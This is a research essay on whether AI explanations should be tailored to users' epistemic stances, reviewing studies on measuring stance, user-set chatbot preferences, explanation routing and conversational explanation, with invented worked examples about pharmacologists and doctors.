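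Measuring how far uncertainty changes a person's judgment would come closer to measuring a stance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both pharmacologists think fenofibrate has a 60% chance of working. They then learn that only 30% of the system's earlier predictions held up. The first lowers her estimate to 55%, while the second lowers his to 35%. A test like this would show how each of them uses an error rate, whatever they say about error rates in general. It would need several predictions per person, since one of them might know something about this particular drug.

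Even then, people's reactions might not reflect a stable trait. According to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, people vary considerably in how they interpret words such as "likely". Numbers don't fully solve the problem, because people's existing beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected how they read ambiguous numerical ranges on those topics. A person could therefore seem tolerant of uncertainty on one topic and strict about it on another, depending on which answer they hoped for.

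Researchers also don't seem to have settled on what to measure. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026), a review of research from 1976 to 2024, found 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. Only one of the three main types treats uncertainty as a trait of the person. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Public Understanding of Scientific Uncertainty* (Beets, Brossard and Scheufele, 2025) used focus groups to find out how people think about scientific uncertainty, then developed a measure of how well they understand it. That measure is useful, but it tests a kind of knowledge, so both pharmacologists could get full marks and still give an error rate different weight.

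### Mechanism against statistics

The two pharmacologists disagree most clearly about whether a mechanism or a track record is better evidence. Vasil and Lombrozo (2022) studied a similar contrast in *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, which opens with a case from a 19th-century Vienna hospital. About 10% of mothers in its First Clinic died of a fever, compared with less than 4% in the Second Clinic. This was fairly strong evidence that something about the First Clinic caused the deaths, but nobody knew how. Ignaz Semmelweis eventually found that doctors there were carrying matter from dead bodies on their hands from autopsies to deliveries.

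In five experiments with 1,730 people, Vasil and Lombrozo varied how strongly a cause and an effect went together and whether people learned the steps connecting them (the mechanism). People rated either how strong the causal link was or how good the explanation was, and some experiments also covered understanding. Both kinds of evidence affected ratings of explanations, but these ratings tended to depend more on the mechanism, and less on the statistics, than ratings of causal strength did.

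These are averages over many people. To turn the method into a measure of stance, researchers could have each person rate several cases and estimate

$$\text{rating} = a + m\,M + c\,C,$$

where $M$ is 1 if the person learns the mechanism and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 if the statistics are strong and 0 if they are weak. Then $m$ is how much a mechanism raises that person's rating, $c$ is how much strong statistics raise it, and $m/(m+c)$ is the share of weight on mechanism.

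Suppose the first pharmacologist rates a claim 2 out of 7 when she has weak statistics and no mechanism, 5 when the mechanism is added, and 3 with strong statistics but no mechanism. Her $m$ is 3 and her $c$ is 1, so she puts 75% of the weight on mechanism. If the second pharmacologist's $m$ is 1 and his $c$ is 3, he puts 25% on it. Everyone would have to see the same cases, since a very convincing mechanism or a very weak correlation would change anyone's ratings.

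I think this is the most promising way to measure the part of a stance that matters most in the fenofibrate example. It measures how people use evidence instead of what they say about it, and no answer is more flattering than another. But given Vasil and Lombrozo's results, the same person will probably seem more interested in mechanism if researchers ask "Is this a good explanation?" than if they ask "How strongly does this cause that?" The drug study asked about explanations. A pharmacologist deciding whether to fund a trial is closer to asking the causal question, so a quiz about explanations could exaggerate how much the mechanism matters to her decision.

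### Whether the three parts go together

If people who want mechanisms also tended to dislike uncertainty and discount statistics, a designer could measure one part of a stance and guess the rest. None of the experiments above measured all three in the same people, so they can't show whether these tendencies occur together.

The nearest evidence comes from *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life*, in which researchers gave people a range of questionnaires and looked for factors, or groups of scores that tend to rise and fall together. Low need for closure, which means being able to tolerate not having a definite answer, belonged mainly to a factor the researchers call prosociality, along with agreeableness, extraversion and respect for other people's viewpoints. It was also linked, less strongly, to another factor, curiosity, which included need for cognition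 and an interest in science.

In this study, coping with uncertainty had at least as much to do with getting along with people as with enjoying hard thinking. Neither factor includes a measure of how people weigh mechanisms against statistics.

Even the wish for information may not be a single trait, as the title of *The non-unitary nature of information preference* indicates. In one questionnaire from that study, people imagine they chose between two retirement funds ten years ago and say whether they would want to know how the fund they rejected had done. Someone could want to know this but have no interest in how often an AI system is wrong.

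If the three parts are independent, designers have a harder job, because splitting people into high and low on each part gives eight types of user, whereas the drug study had two personas. Suppose a quiz sorts people correctly on each part 78.4% of the time, a figure from an example below. If its mistakes are also independent, it will get all three parts right for only $0.784^3$, or about 48%, of users. A designer could avoid this by measuring only the part that affects the choice of explanation, but "adapting to a taste for mechanism" would then describe the design more accurately than "adapting to a stance".

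### Questionnaires about knowledge

Education researchers also use questionnaires about epistemic beliefs, which are beliefs about what knowledge is and how people acquire it. In *Observing the World Through Your Own Lenses*, students rated four statements about whether scientific knowledge changes, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One statement was that new discoveries may change what researchers believe in the future.

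The reliability was 0.90. For a set of $k$ statements whose answers have an average correlation of $r$, reliability is roughly

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r},$$

so a reliability of 0.90 with four statements means an average correlation of about 0.69. Students answered the four statements almost as if they were one. This makes the score precise, but it also means that the score covers very little. The two pharmacologists would probably both agree strongly that science changes, and their answers would give a designer no help in choosing an explanation for either.

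These four statements belong to a larger questionnaire. The study cites earlier work that supports the questionnaire's reliability and validity in several groups of students. High reliability can't establish that the questionnaire's factors replicate, which requires the same statements to group together again in new samples. Answers to the four statements may correlate strongly with one another and almost as strongly with answers to statements meant to measure something else.

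A designer also needs the answers to hold across subject areas. A student might think that nutrition science changes every few years and that chemistry is mostly settled, and could be right about both. Asking about "science" in general averages over these differences. We should expect some of this variation if, as Barzilai and Chinn argue, good thinking includes changing standards to suit the circumstances.

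We can estimate how much variation would matter. Suppose a person's scores in two subjects have a correlation of $\rho$ and follow the usual bell curves, and we split people at the median in each subject. The chance that someone falls in the same half both times is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, this is exactly two thirds. So a designer who perfectly measured people's stances on chemistry and used them to choose explanations about nutrition would choose wrongly for one person in three, compared with one in two by guessing.

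The same formula gives the share of people that an imperfectly reliable score puts in the correct half, if $\rho$ is the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.90, that share is about 90%. Gaviria and Corredor report a reliability of 0.63 for the cognitive reflection test, which would put about 79% in the correct half. Most of the people it misplaced would be close to the middle, so they would probably lose less from getting the wrong explanation.

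### Working out a stance from someone's questions

A system could skip the questionnaires and infer a person's stance from their behaviour, such as the questions they ask. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, show how difficult this is. They interviewed each of 24 people with little or no experience of AI about either a system that predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Participants had to vote on whether to adopt the system. They first questioned an interviewer freely for 15 minutes, then for another 15 minutes with a list of possible questions.

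The researchers sorted the questions by what they call explanatory stances, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Each stance gives a different explanation of why an alarm clock buzzes. The mechanical explanation is that a circuit closed and connected the power to the buzzer. The design explanation is that the clock is working as it should, by going off at the set time. The intentional explanation is that its owner wanted enough time before work. These stances concern which aspect of a thing a person asks about, so they differ from epistemic stances, which concern what evidence would convince that person. But a system that tried to infer epistemic stances from questions would face the same problems.

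One problem is that the boundaries between stances are unclear. When a participant asked, "What is the sample size of the training data?", Schmude and colleagues classed the question as mechanical because it concerns a part of the system. When another said, "The sample size of the data, I assume, is large enough?", the researchers thought the design stance fitted better because the question raises the issue of what the sample has to be large enough for. Some questions could belong to more than one stance, so the researchers chose the likeliest from the wording and the conversation. They note that "How often does the system make mistakes?" could be a request for different kinds of information.

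That last example makes it hard to identify people like the second pharmacologist. He would ask almost exactly that question, but someone else might ask it to learn which part of the system fails, or who would be responsible for a mistake. Three coders checked their agreement about the topics of the questions, but Schmude and colleagues don't describe a similar check for the stances. Without one, we can't tell how much a person's apparent stance depends on who coded it.

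Questions also varied greatly with the system discussed. Of the 31 questions about which features a system considers, 28 concerned the employment system. Of the 34 about what a system can do, 30 concerned the wristband. People who saw high risks in a system asked more about the intentions behind it, while people who saw low risks asked more about how it operates. However, each participant discussed only one system. Most of those who discussed the employment system were job-seekers or personnel counsellors, while most of those who discussed the wristband were retired. The study therefore can't show whether the same person would ask the same kinds of questions about both.

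The list of questions also changed what people asked. Many technical questions came up only after participants had seen it. All seven questions about the predictions' reliability came after the list, although some people had already asked about errors and limitations. A system that inferred stances from the first 15 minutes would have concluded that nobody wanted to know how reliable the predictions were, and would have changed that conclusion for some people after the second 15 minutes.

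A more basic objection to inferring stances from questions is that people ask about what they don't know, so their questions partly measure momentary uncertainty. If the first pharmacologist already knows how fenofibrate acts on arteries, she has no reason to ask about it. She might instead ask how often the system is right, and the system could class her with her colleague even though the mechanism convinced her. To avoid this, the system would need information about her existing knowledge as well as her questions.

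Schmude and colleagues suggest using a person's earlier questions to interpret a new one, or asking why they want the information. They also recommend encouraging people to move between stances, because participants found the list useful for raising things they hadn't considered. That second recommendation is nearly the opposite of fitting explanations to a stance. If people benefit from questions they wouldn't have thought to ask, a system that gives them more of what they usually ask for could leave them worse informed.

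### What a short quiz is worth

Even a good measure will misplace some people, and we can work out how much this costs. In the background section's invented example, with two groups of equal size, matching raised the average score from 72.5 to 77.5, and every misplaced person lost 10 points. If a quiz places a share $q$ of people correctly, the gain from matching is therefore

$$5 - 10\,(1 - q).$$

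Suppose the quiz has three questions, each of which points to the right group with probability $p$, and the majority decides. If mistakes on the three questions are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.7$, this is $0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$, so the quiz is right 78.4% of the time. The table compares this with other ways of sorting people.

| How people are sorted | Placed correctly | Gain from matching |
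|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 100% | 5.0 points |
| Nine questions, each right 70% of the time | 90.1% | 4.0 points |
| Three questions, each right 70% of the time | 78.4% | 2.8 points |
| A perfect measure from another subject ($\rho = 0.5$) | 66.7% | 1.7 points |
| Three questions, each right 60% of the time | 64.8% | 1.5 points |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 0 |

A three-question quiz can lose almost half of the possible gain, or more than two thirds if the questions are slightly worse. The loss would be greater still if the questions overlapped. If someone who misreads one question misreads all three in the same way, the second and third add nothing, and the quiz is right only 70% of the time. Longer quizzes do better, but nine questions are a lot for someone who wants to read one explanation.

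A short quiz is even harder to justify when the groups are uneven. Suppose 13 out of 15 people share a stance, the same split as among the written responses in the drug study. A designer who assumes that everyone has the common stance is right 87% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the quiz. If the common stance is group A's in the invented example, giving everyone the mechanistic explanation produces an average score of 78.0, and using the quiz lowers it to 77.2. Perfect sorting would produce 79.3, a gain of only 1.3 points over giving everyone the same explanation.

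The quiz also makes the rarer stance look more common than it is. If only 2 in 15 people hold it, a quiz that is right 78.4% of the time will assign about 6 out of 22 people to it, most of them wrongly. The drug study's quiz assigned 12 out of 22 people to its rarer stance. Coin tosses would have assigned about 11, so a quiz that measured nothing could have produced the same result.

A designer who knows the groups are uneven can use the quiz more carefully, by treating the common stance as the default and changing it only when the answers are strong enough evidence. With the same three questions, two answers that point to the rarer stance aren't enough, because the person is still more likely to hold the common one. If all three answers point to it, the odds are

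$$\frac{2}{13} \times \frac{0.7^3}{0.3^3} \approx 1.95,$$

or about a 66% chance that the person holds the rarer stance. Switching explanations only in that case places 88.9% of people correctly. It raises the average score from 78.0 to 78.2, a gain of 0.2 points in return for three questions to every user.

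## Letting users say what they need to know

A short quiz puts many people in the wrong group, and even a correct result can go out of date. Some researchers would let people say what they want from an explanation, either in advance or when they get stuck, instead of sorting them into groups. But people don't always know what to ask for, and asking takes time.

### A profile that users fill in

Clark and colleagues would let chatbot users set their preferences in advance. Their Epistemic Alignment Framework sets the user's three-part profile, $E_u = \langle r_u, p_u, t_u \rangle$ (tolerance for error, ranking of responses and wanted aids), beside a profile of the same form, $E_s$, which describes how the system actually responds. The two are misaligned when

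$$d(E_u, E_s) > \theta,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the profiles and $\theta$ is the largest acceptable distance. Clark and colleagues don't specify how to measure the distance or where to set the limit, so the example below uses invented numbers and a simple way of measuring it.

Suppose the penalty is $1-r$ for stating a false claim and $r$ for leaving out a true one, so a user with a low $r$ mainly wants to avoid false claims. If a claim is true with probability $q$, stating it has an expected penalty of $(1-q)(1-r)$ and leaving it out has an expected penalty of $qr$, so the system should state the claim when $q > 1-r$. If the second pharmacologist, who trusts track records, sets $r$ at 0.2, the system should show him only claims that are more than 80% likely to be true. A system that used $r = 0.7$ would show him any claim more than 30% likely to be true.

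| | Pharmacologist | System | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error, $r$ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Ranking, $p$ | error rate, mechanism, summary | mechanism, summary, error rate | 2 of 3 pairs in a different order, 0.67 |
| Aids, $t$ | citations, confidence score | citations | 1 of 4 possible aids, 0.25 |

The average difference is 0.47, which is a problem if the limit is 0.3. The system could lower the average to 0.25 by putting the error rate first and adopting the rest of his ranking, but it would still show him many claims he considers too doubtful. If tolerance for error counted for half of the total, the average would instead be 0.31, which is still over the limit. So someone has to decide how much each part of the formula matters, and users may disagree about that too.

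The first pharmacologist could have the same tolerance for error and want the same aids. Only her ranking would have to differ, by putting the mechanism first. This makes the profile less helpful than it looks, because the ranking records what people like, which may not be what helps them.

The framework also keeps static user attributes. Clark and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to make a secure password. The best answer for a security professional differs from the best one for an ordinary consumer.

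### What people already ask chatbots for

To see whether people want this kind of control, Clark and colleagues collected 128 custom instructions from Reddit. These are standing requests that a chatbot applies to every conversation. The researchers used GPT-4o to label which of ten problems that the framework covers each instruction addressed, including when a model should decline to answer, how much it should hedge, how it should cite sources and how to avoid sycophancy. Two experts then checked the labels. About 92% of the instructions addressed at least one problem, and about 80% addressed several.

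The ten problems are broad, so the high figures aren't very surprising. Telling a chatbot to use code for tasks that need accuracy counts, and so does telling it to ask the user relevant questions. People who post their instructions on Reddit probably also care more than most about how a chatbot responds.

The instructions themselves are more informative, because people wanted opposite things. One person told the chatbot to avoid "Morality Advice and Qualifiers", while another wanted it to admit when it couldn't answer with high confidence. A third wanted it to support its claims with citations, well-known studies or expert opinions. No single default would suit everyone. These requests come close to epistemic stances, since they concern uncertainty and evidence. However, Clark and colleagues print no example of a user asking for mechanisms rather than track records, or the reverse.

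Many people made their requests indirectly. Some told the chatbot to act as the most qualified expert in the subject, so it had to guess what evidence such an expert would offer. Others invented their own settings, such as a verbosity scale from 1 for brief replies to 3 for in-depth discussion. Clark and colleagues call this prompt sharing "folklore" because people copy prompts from communities they trust, though nobody has measured whether the prompts work.

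A prompt may not help users even if it gets them what they ask for. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased people's trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random. Someone who asks for citations but never opens them could end up worse off, trusting the answer more without having checked it.

Clark and colleagues also reviewed what OpenAI and Anthropic had published by early 2025 about their models and products. OpenAI's guidelines for its models touched on all ten problems. But neither company's chatbot had specific settings for citation standards, uncertainty or the balance of perspectives, and users had no way to check whether a model had followed their preferences.

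Clark and colleagues propose adding such settings and marking each response to show how the settings affected it. The system would also suggest changes based on a user's behaviour and explain the trade-offs between settings. They did not build this interface or test whether it would improve anyone's judgments.

### What the settings control in 2026

The companies have added more settings since then, but most concern style. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four that users can turn up or down: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. They date from December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. None controls how much evidence ChatGPT gives or how it expresses uncertainty. Turning down the warmth, for example, is not supposed to change an answer's length or completeness.

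Users can also choose a personality. OpenAI describes these as changes in style and tone, but some also slightly change what an answer includes. "Efficient" occasionally cites sources for factual claims, and "Candid" points out risks and gaps. Someone who wants citations can therefore choose Efficient and get a few, but the answers will also be short and plain.

The personalities may also affect how confident an answer sounds. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket. The default answer begins "Technically… maybe", while Candid's begins "Short answer: not really". These are only sample answers, but they suggest that someone who picks a personality for its directness could also get answers that sound more or less certain, without asking for that.

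Anthropic relies more on written requests. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* listed account-wide preferences, separate instructions for each project, and styles that affect the form of Claude's responses. The ready-made styles in *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* are Formal, Concise and Explanatory. Explanatory is for learning new concepts, but it doesn't let a user choose whether an explanation covers mechanisms or error rates.

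So in either chatbot, a pharmacologist who wants error rates has to write that down. Written instructions have an advantage over the dials that Clark and colleagues propose, because they can be conditional. She could ask for the mechanism first in general, but for the track record whenever she is deciding whether to run a trial. She can also write separate instructions for each project to suit different kinds of work.

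However, many people won't write anything. *3 hidden ChatGPT settings most people never turn on* (Caswell, 2026) includes custom instructions among the three. A system can fill the gap by learning from earlier conversations, but this brings back the sorting that users' own requests were supposed to replace. Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* describes a feature, given to all users by Anthropic in March 2026, that builds a running summary of details such as a person's role and preferred response format. The role is a static user attribute and the preferred format is an explanation preference, though users can at least view and change the memory settings.

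### Choosing an explanation by the question

Settings also don't tell a system what is puzzling someone right now. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that the right explanation depends on this momentary uncertainty. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Different explanation methods answer different questions.
2. At any given moment, a user is uncertain about something specific, so only some of the methods can help.
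3. Users express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but conventional systems need someone to choose a method.
4. We can't assume that users know how to match their questions to methods.

The method they get may therefore be one that doesn't answer their question. Vlases and Morrison call this the selection problem. To state it formally, let $x$ be the input to an AI model, $y$ its output and $E$ the set of available explanation methods. The user's state is

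$$\omega = (x, y, \phi),$$

where $\phi$ is the gap in the user's understanding, including why they want to fill it. Let $E^*(\omega)$ be the methods in $E$ that would fill the gap. If $\hat{e}$ is the method that someone actually chooses, the selection problem occurs when

$$\hat{e} \notin E^*(\omega).$$

Suppose an AI system reports an abnormality on a chest X-ray, and a doctor suspects that the system was reacting to the patient's pacemaker. A heat map showing which parts of the image influenced the result could help her check. A similar X-ray from the training data probably wouldn't, so if she chose that instead, she would run into the selection problem.

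The argument shows that users can choose badly, but not how often they do. Vlases and Morrison cite earlier work in which people found it hard to tell some types of question apart, and they call for studies of how unreliable users' choices are. They also count a choice the developer made in advance as the user's choice, although the two problems need different remedies. A developer who offers only heat maps needs to add other methods, while a user who can't choose among five methods needs help choosing.

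Their solution uses a language model to identify what kind of question the user has typed and send it to a program that produces the right kind of explanation. In their medical imaging example, Gemini 2.5 Flash does this in a "Smart" mode. Users who already know which method they want can select it directly.

Vlases and Morrison propose this design but don't test it against alternatives. They say an immediate next step is to compare it with simply showing users the available methods. Until someone does, we don't know whether the model would choose methods better than a doctor with a clearly labelled menu.

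The design also has two limits that better routing wouldn't remove. One is that $E^*(\omega)$ can be empty. The methods Vlases and Morrison describe include heat maps, counterfactuals and similar examples, none of which shows how often the system is wrong. If the second pharmacologist asked for an error rate, the router would have nothing suitable to send him.

The router is also limited because it uses only the question, which may not show what the user needs to know. Two patients might both ask "Why did I get this result?", one to learn about the disease and the other to find out what would change the result. If no single method suits both, any rule based only on the question will fail one of them. Vlases and Morrison accept that a question may express a user's uncertainty badly, and suggest that the system could first ask about the user's goal.

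A stance might also help here. If the system has learned that one pharmacologist is nearly always asking about the error rate when he says "Is this right?", it can interpret the question without asking him again what he means.

### Finding out during the conversation

Asking users about their goal turns the explanation into a conversation. In what researchers call the co-constructive view, the explainer and the listener work out together what needs explaining. The explainer starts with a guess about what the listener knows and wants, watches for signs of understanding or confusion, and revises the guess. The listener asks questions and shows what is still unclear. This can meet needs that choosing the right explanation at the start would miss, because people often discover what they don't understand only after hearing part of the answer.

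Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024), in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, studied how human explainers revise their view of a listener. Nine students each explained the board game Quarto to someone, without the game in front of them. The researchers interviewed the explainers before and after. They also showed them video clips of the conversation and asked what the listener had needed to know at those moments.

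The researchers sorted the answers into two kinds. "Architecture" covers the pieces, the rules and how to win, while "Relevance" covers topics like strategy and the purpose of a rule. Both describe what the listener wanted to know about the game rather than what evidence would convince them, so neither is an epistemic stance.

As the conversations went on, explainers relied less on guesswork. When they watched clips from the start, 11 of their 27 comments about the listener's interests referred to something the listener had expressed. This rose to 68 of 89 for clips from the middle and 27 of 29 for clips from the end. The explainers were particularly bad at anticipating questions about Relevance. One listener had to ask why they should hand over a piece that would let the other player win.

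Before the conversations, the explainers expected listeners to care more about Relevance (107 comments) than Architecture (58). In the clips, Architecture came up far more often. But this may not show that the explainers had misjudged their listeners, because the first interviews asked what a listener would enjoy or consider important about board games, while the later ones asked about "knowledge needs". The growing share of interests that listeners expressed is better evidence, since it comes from comparing clips with other clips.

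The study is small, and it measured what explainers believed, not what listeners understood, but it gives a reason to be careful about copying human explainers. The explainers repeatedly said they couldn't always pay attention to the listener's needs because they were concentrating on the explanation. Some also stopped when they thought the listener still had gaps, which was sometimes sensible because the remaining details didn't matter much or could only be learned by playing the game. An AI system might be better able to explain and keep track of a listener at the same time, but Schaffer and colleagues didn't test one.

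Deng and colleagues let 24 people choose among a causal graph, plain text and a story. Twenty said they switched formats because they were uncertain about something specific. Fifteen said their choice depended on how familiar the subject was. They relied more on the graph for questions about education, and wanted more text for questions about rice farming and supply chains. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, though, so practice or tiredness may also have affected which format they used.

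One participant shows why a fixed profile could fail. This person didn't understand how the leaf area of rice plants was connected with the plants falling over until the story made it clear, but also complained that the story added unnecessary information. A system that classified this participant as someone who likes stories, or as someone who doesn't, would have been wrong part of the time.

Another participant never opened the story in any task, as we would expect if some people have lasting preferences. So the study supports adapting explanations to the moment, but it doesn't show that lasting differences are unimportant.

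Twenty-two of the 24 also complained about length, repetition or jargon, and some read only the end of the plain text. When the researchers asked about an ideal explanation, 21 wanted it in layers or on demand, for example with a short conclusion first and details when they needed them. This is a stated preference, but it fits how they dealt with the long texts.

Deng and colleagues propose that future studies test an interface that offers more help when it detects signs that the user is uncertain, such as repeated viewing or follow-up questions, and lets the user decide whether to open it.

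### One doctor at two moments

Suppose a doctor has a patient with a cough and a fever. She expects pneumonia, but an AI system reports a blood clot in the lungs. She is surprised and wants to know what on the scan led to the report. Ten minutes later she has to decide whether to start blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, so now she wants to know how often such reports are wrong.

In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) describe a debate between people who think medical AI must explain each decision and people who think high accuracy is enough. They find limitations in both positions and doubt that either addresses clinicians' worries. The doctor in this example has a use for both explanations of decisions and evidence of accuracy, but at different times.

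A system that gave her a fixed stance would probably serve her well at one of these moments and badly at the other. A profile like the one Clark and colleagues describe has the same weakness unless she changes her ranking between them. A router could handle both moments if she asked clear questions and the error rate was among its options. But if she typed "Can I trust this?" both times, it would have to guess or ask what she meant. A conversation could clear that up, but it would take more of her time.

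A defender of stances can reply that a stance is only meant as a starting point, and that a good first guess saves people from asking. An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Suppose half of the doctors lean towards mechanisms and half towards track records. The table gives the share of each group that needs the mechanism; the rest need the error rate.

| | Surprised by a result | About to act on it |
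|---|---|---|
| Doctors who lean towards mechanisms | 90% | 40% |
| Doctors who lean towards track records | 60% | 10% |

If both moments are equally common, explaining the mechanism to everyone is right half the time. Suppose also that a doctor loses 50 seconds when she gets the wrong explanation first, and 15 seconds when the system asks what she needs.

| How the system chooses | Right first time | Average time lost |
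|---|---|---|
| The mechanism for everyone | 50% | 25 seconds |
| By the doctor's stance | 65% | 17.5 seconds |
| By asking every time | 100% | 15 seconds |
| By the moment | 75% | 12.5 seconds |

Starting from the stance is better than treating everyone alike, but in this example the moment is a better starting point. The system might be able to detect the moment without asking, because a doctor who has just opened a result is using a different screen from one who is ordering a treatment. Once the moment is identified, the stance adds nothing here, because most doctors of both kinds need the mechanism when they are surprised and the error rate when they are about to act.

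Knowing a doctor's stance would still help if the numbers were slightly different. If 60% of the doctors who lean towards mechanisms still needed the mechanism when about to act, choosing the explanation by the moment alone would be right 70% of the time, and choosing it by both moment and stance would be right 75% of the time. Researchers could test which pattern is closer to the truth by following the same doctors through both moments, but none of the experiments described so far did this.

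The calculation also holds only if a doctor notices when she has the wrong explanation. If she doesn't, she may treat the patient based on a convincing heat map without learning that the system is often wrong in such cases, which could do far more harm than losing 50 seconds.

Asking the doctor what she needs to know has a similar weakness, because she may not think of the question that matters. In the interviews by Schmude and colleagues, nobody asked how reliable the predictions were until they had seen a list of possible questions. A very short list might be a good compromise. Two buttons labelled "What did it react to?" and "How often is it wrong?" would take her a second or two to use, and would remind her of the second question if she had only thought of the first.
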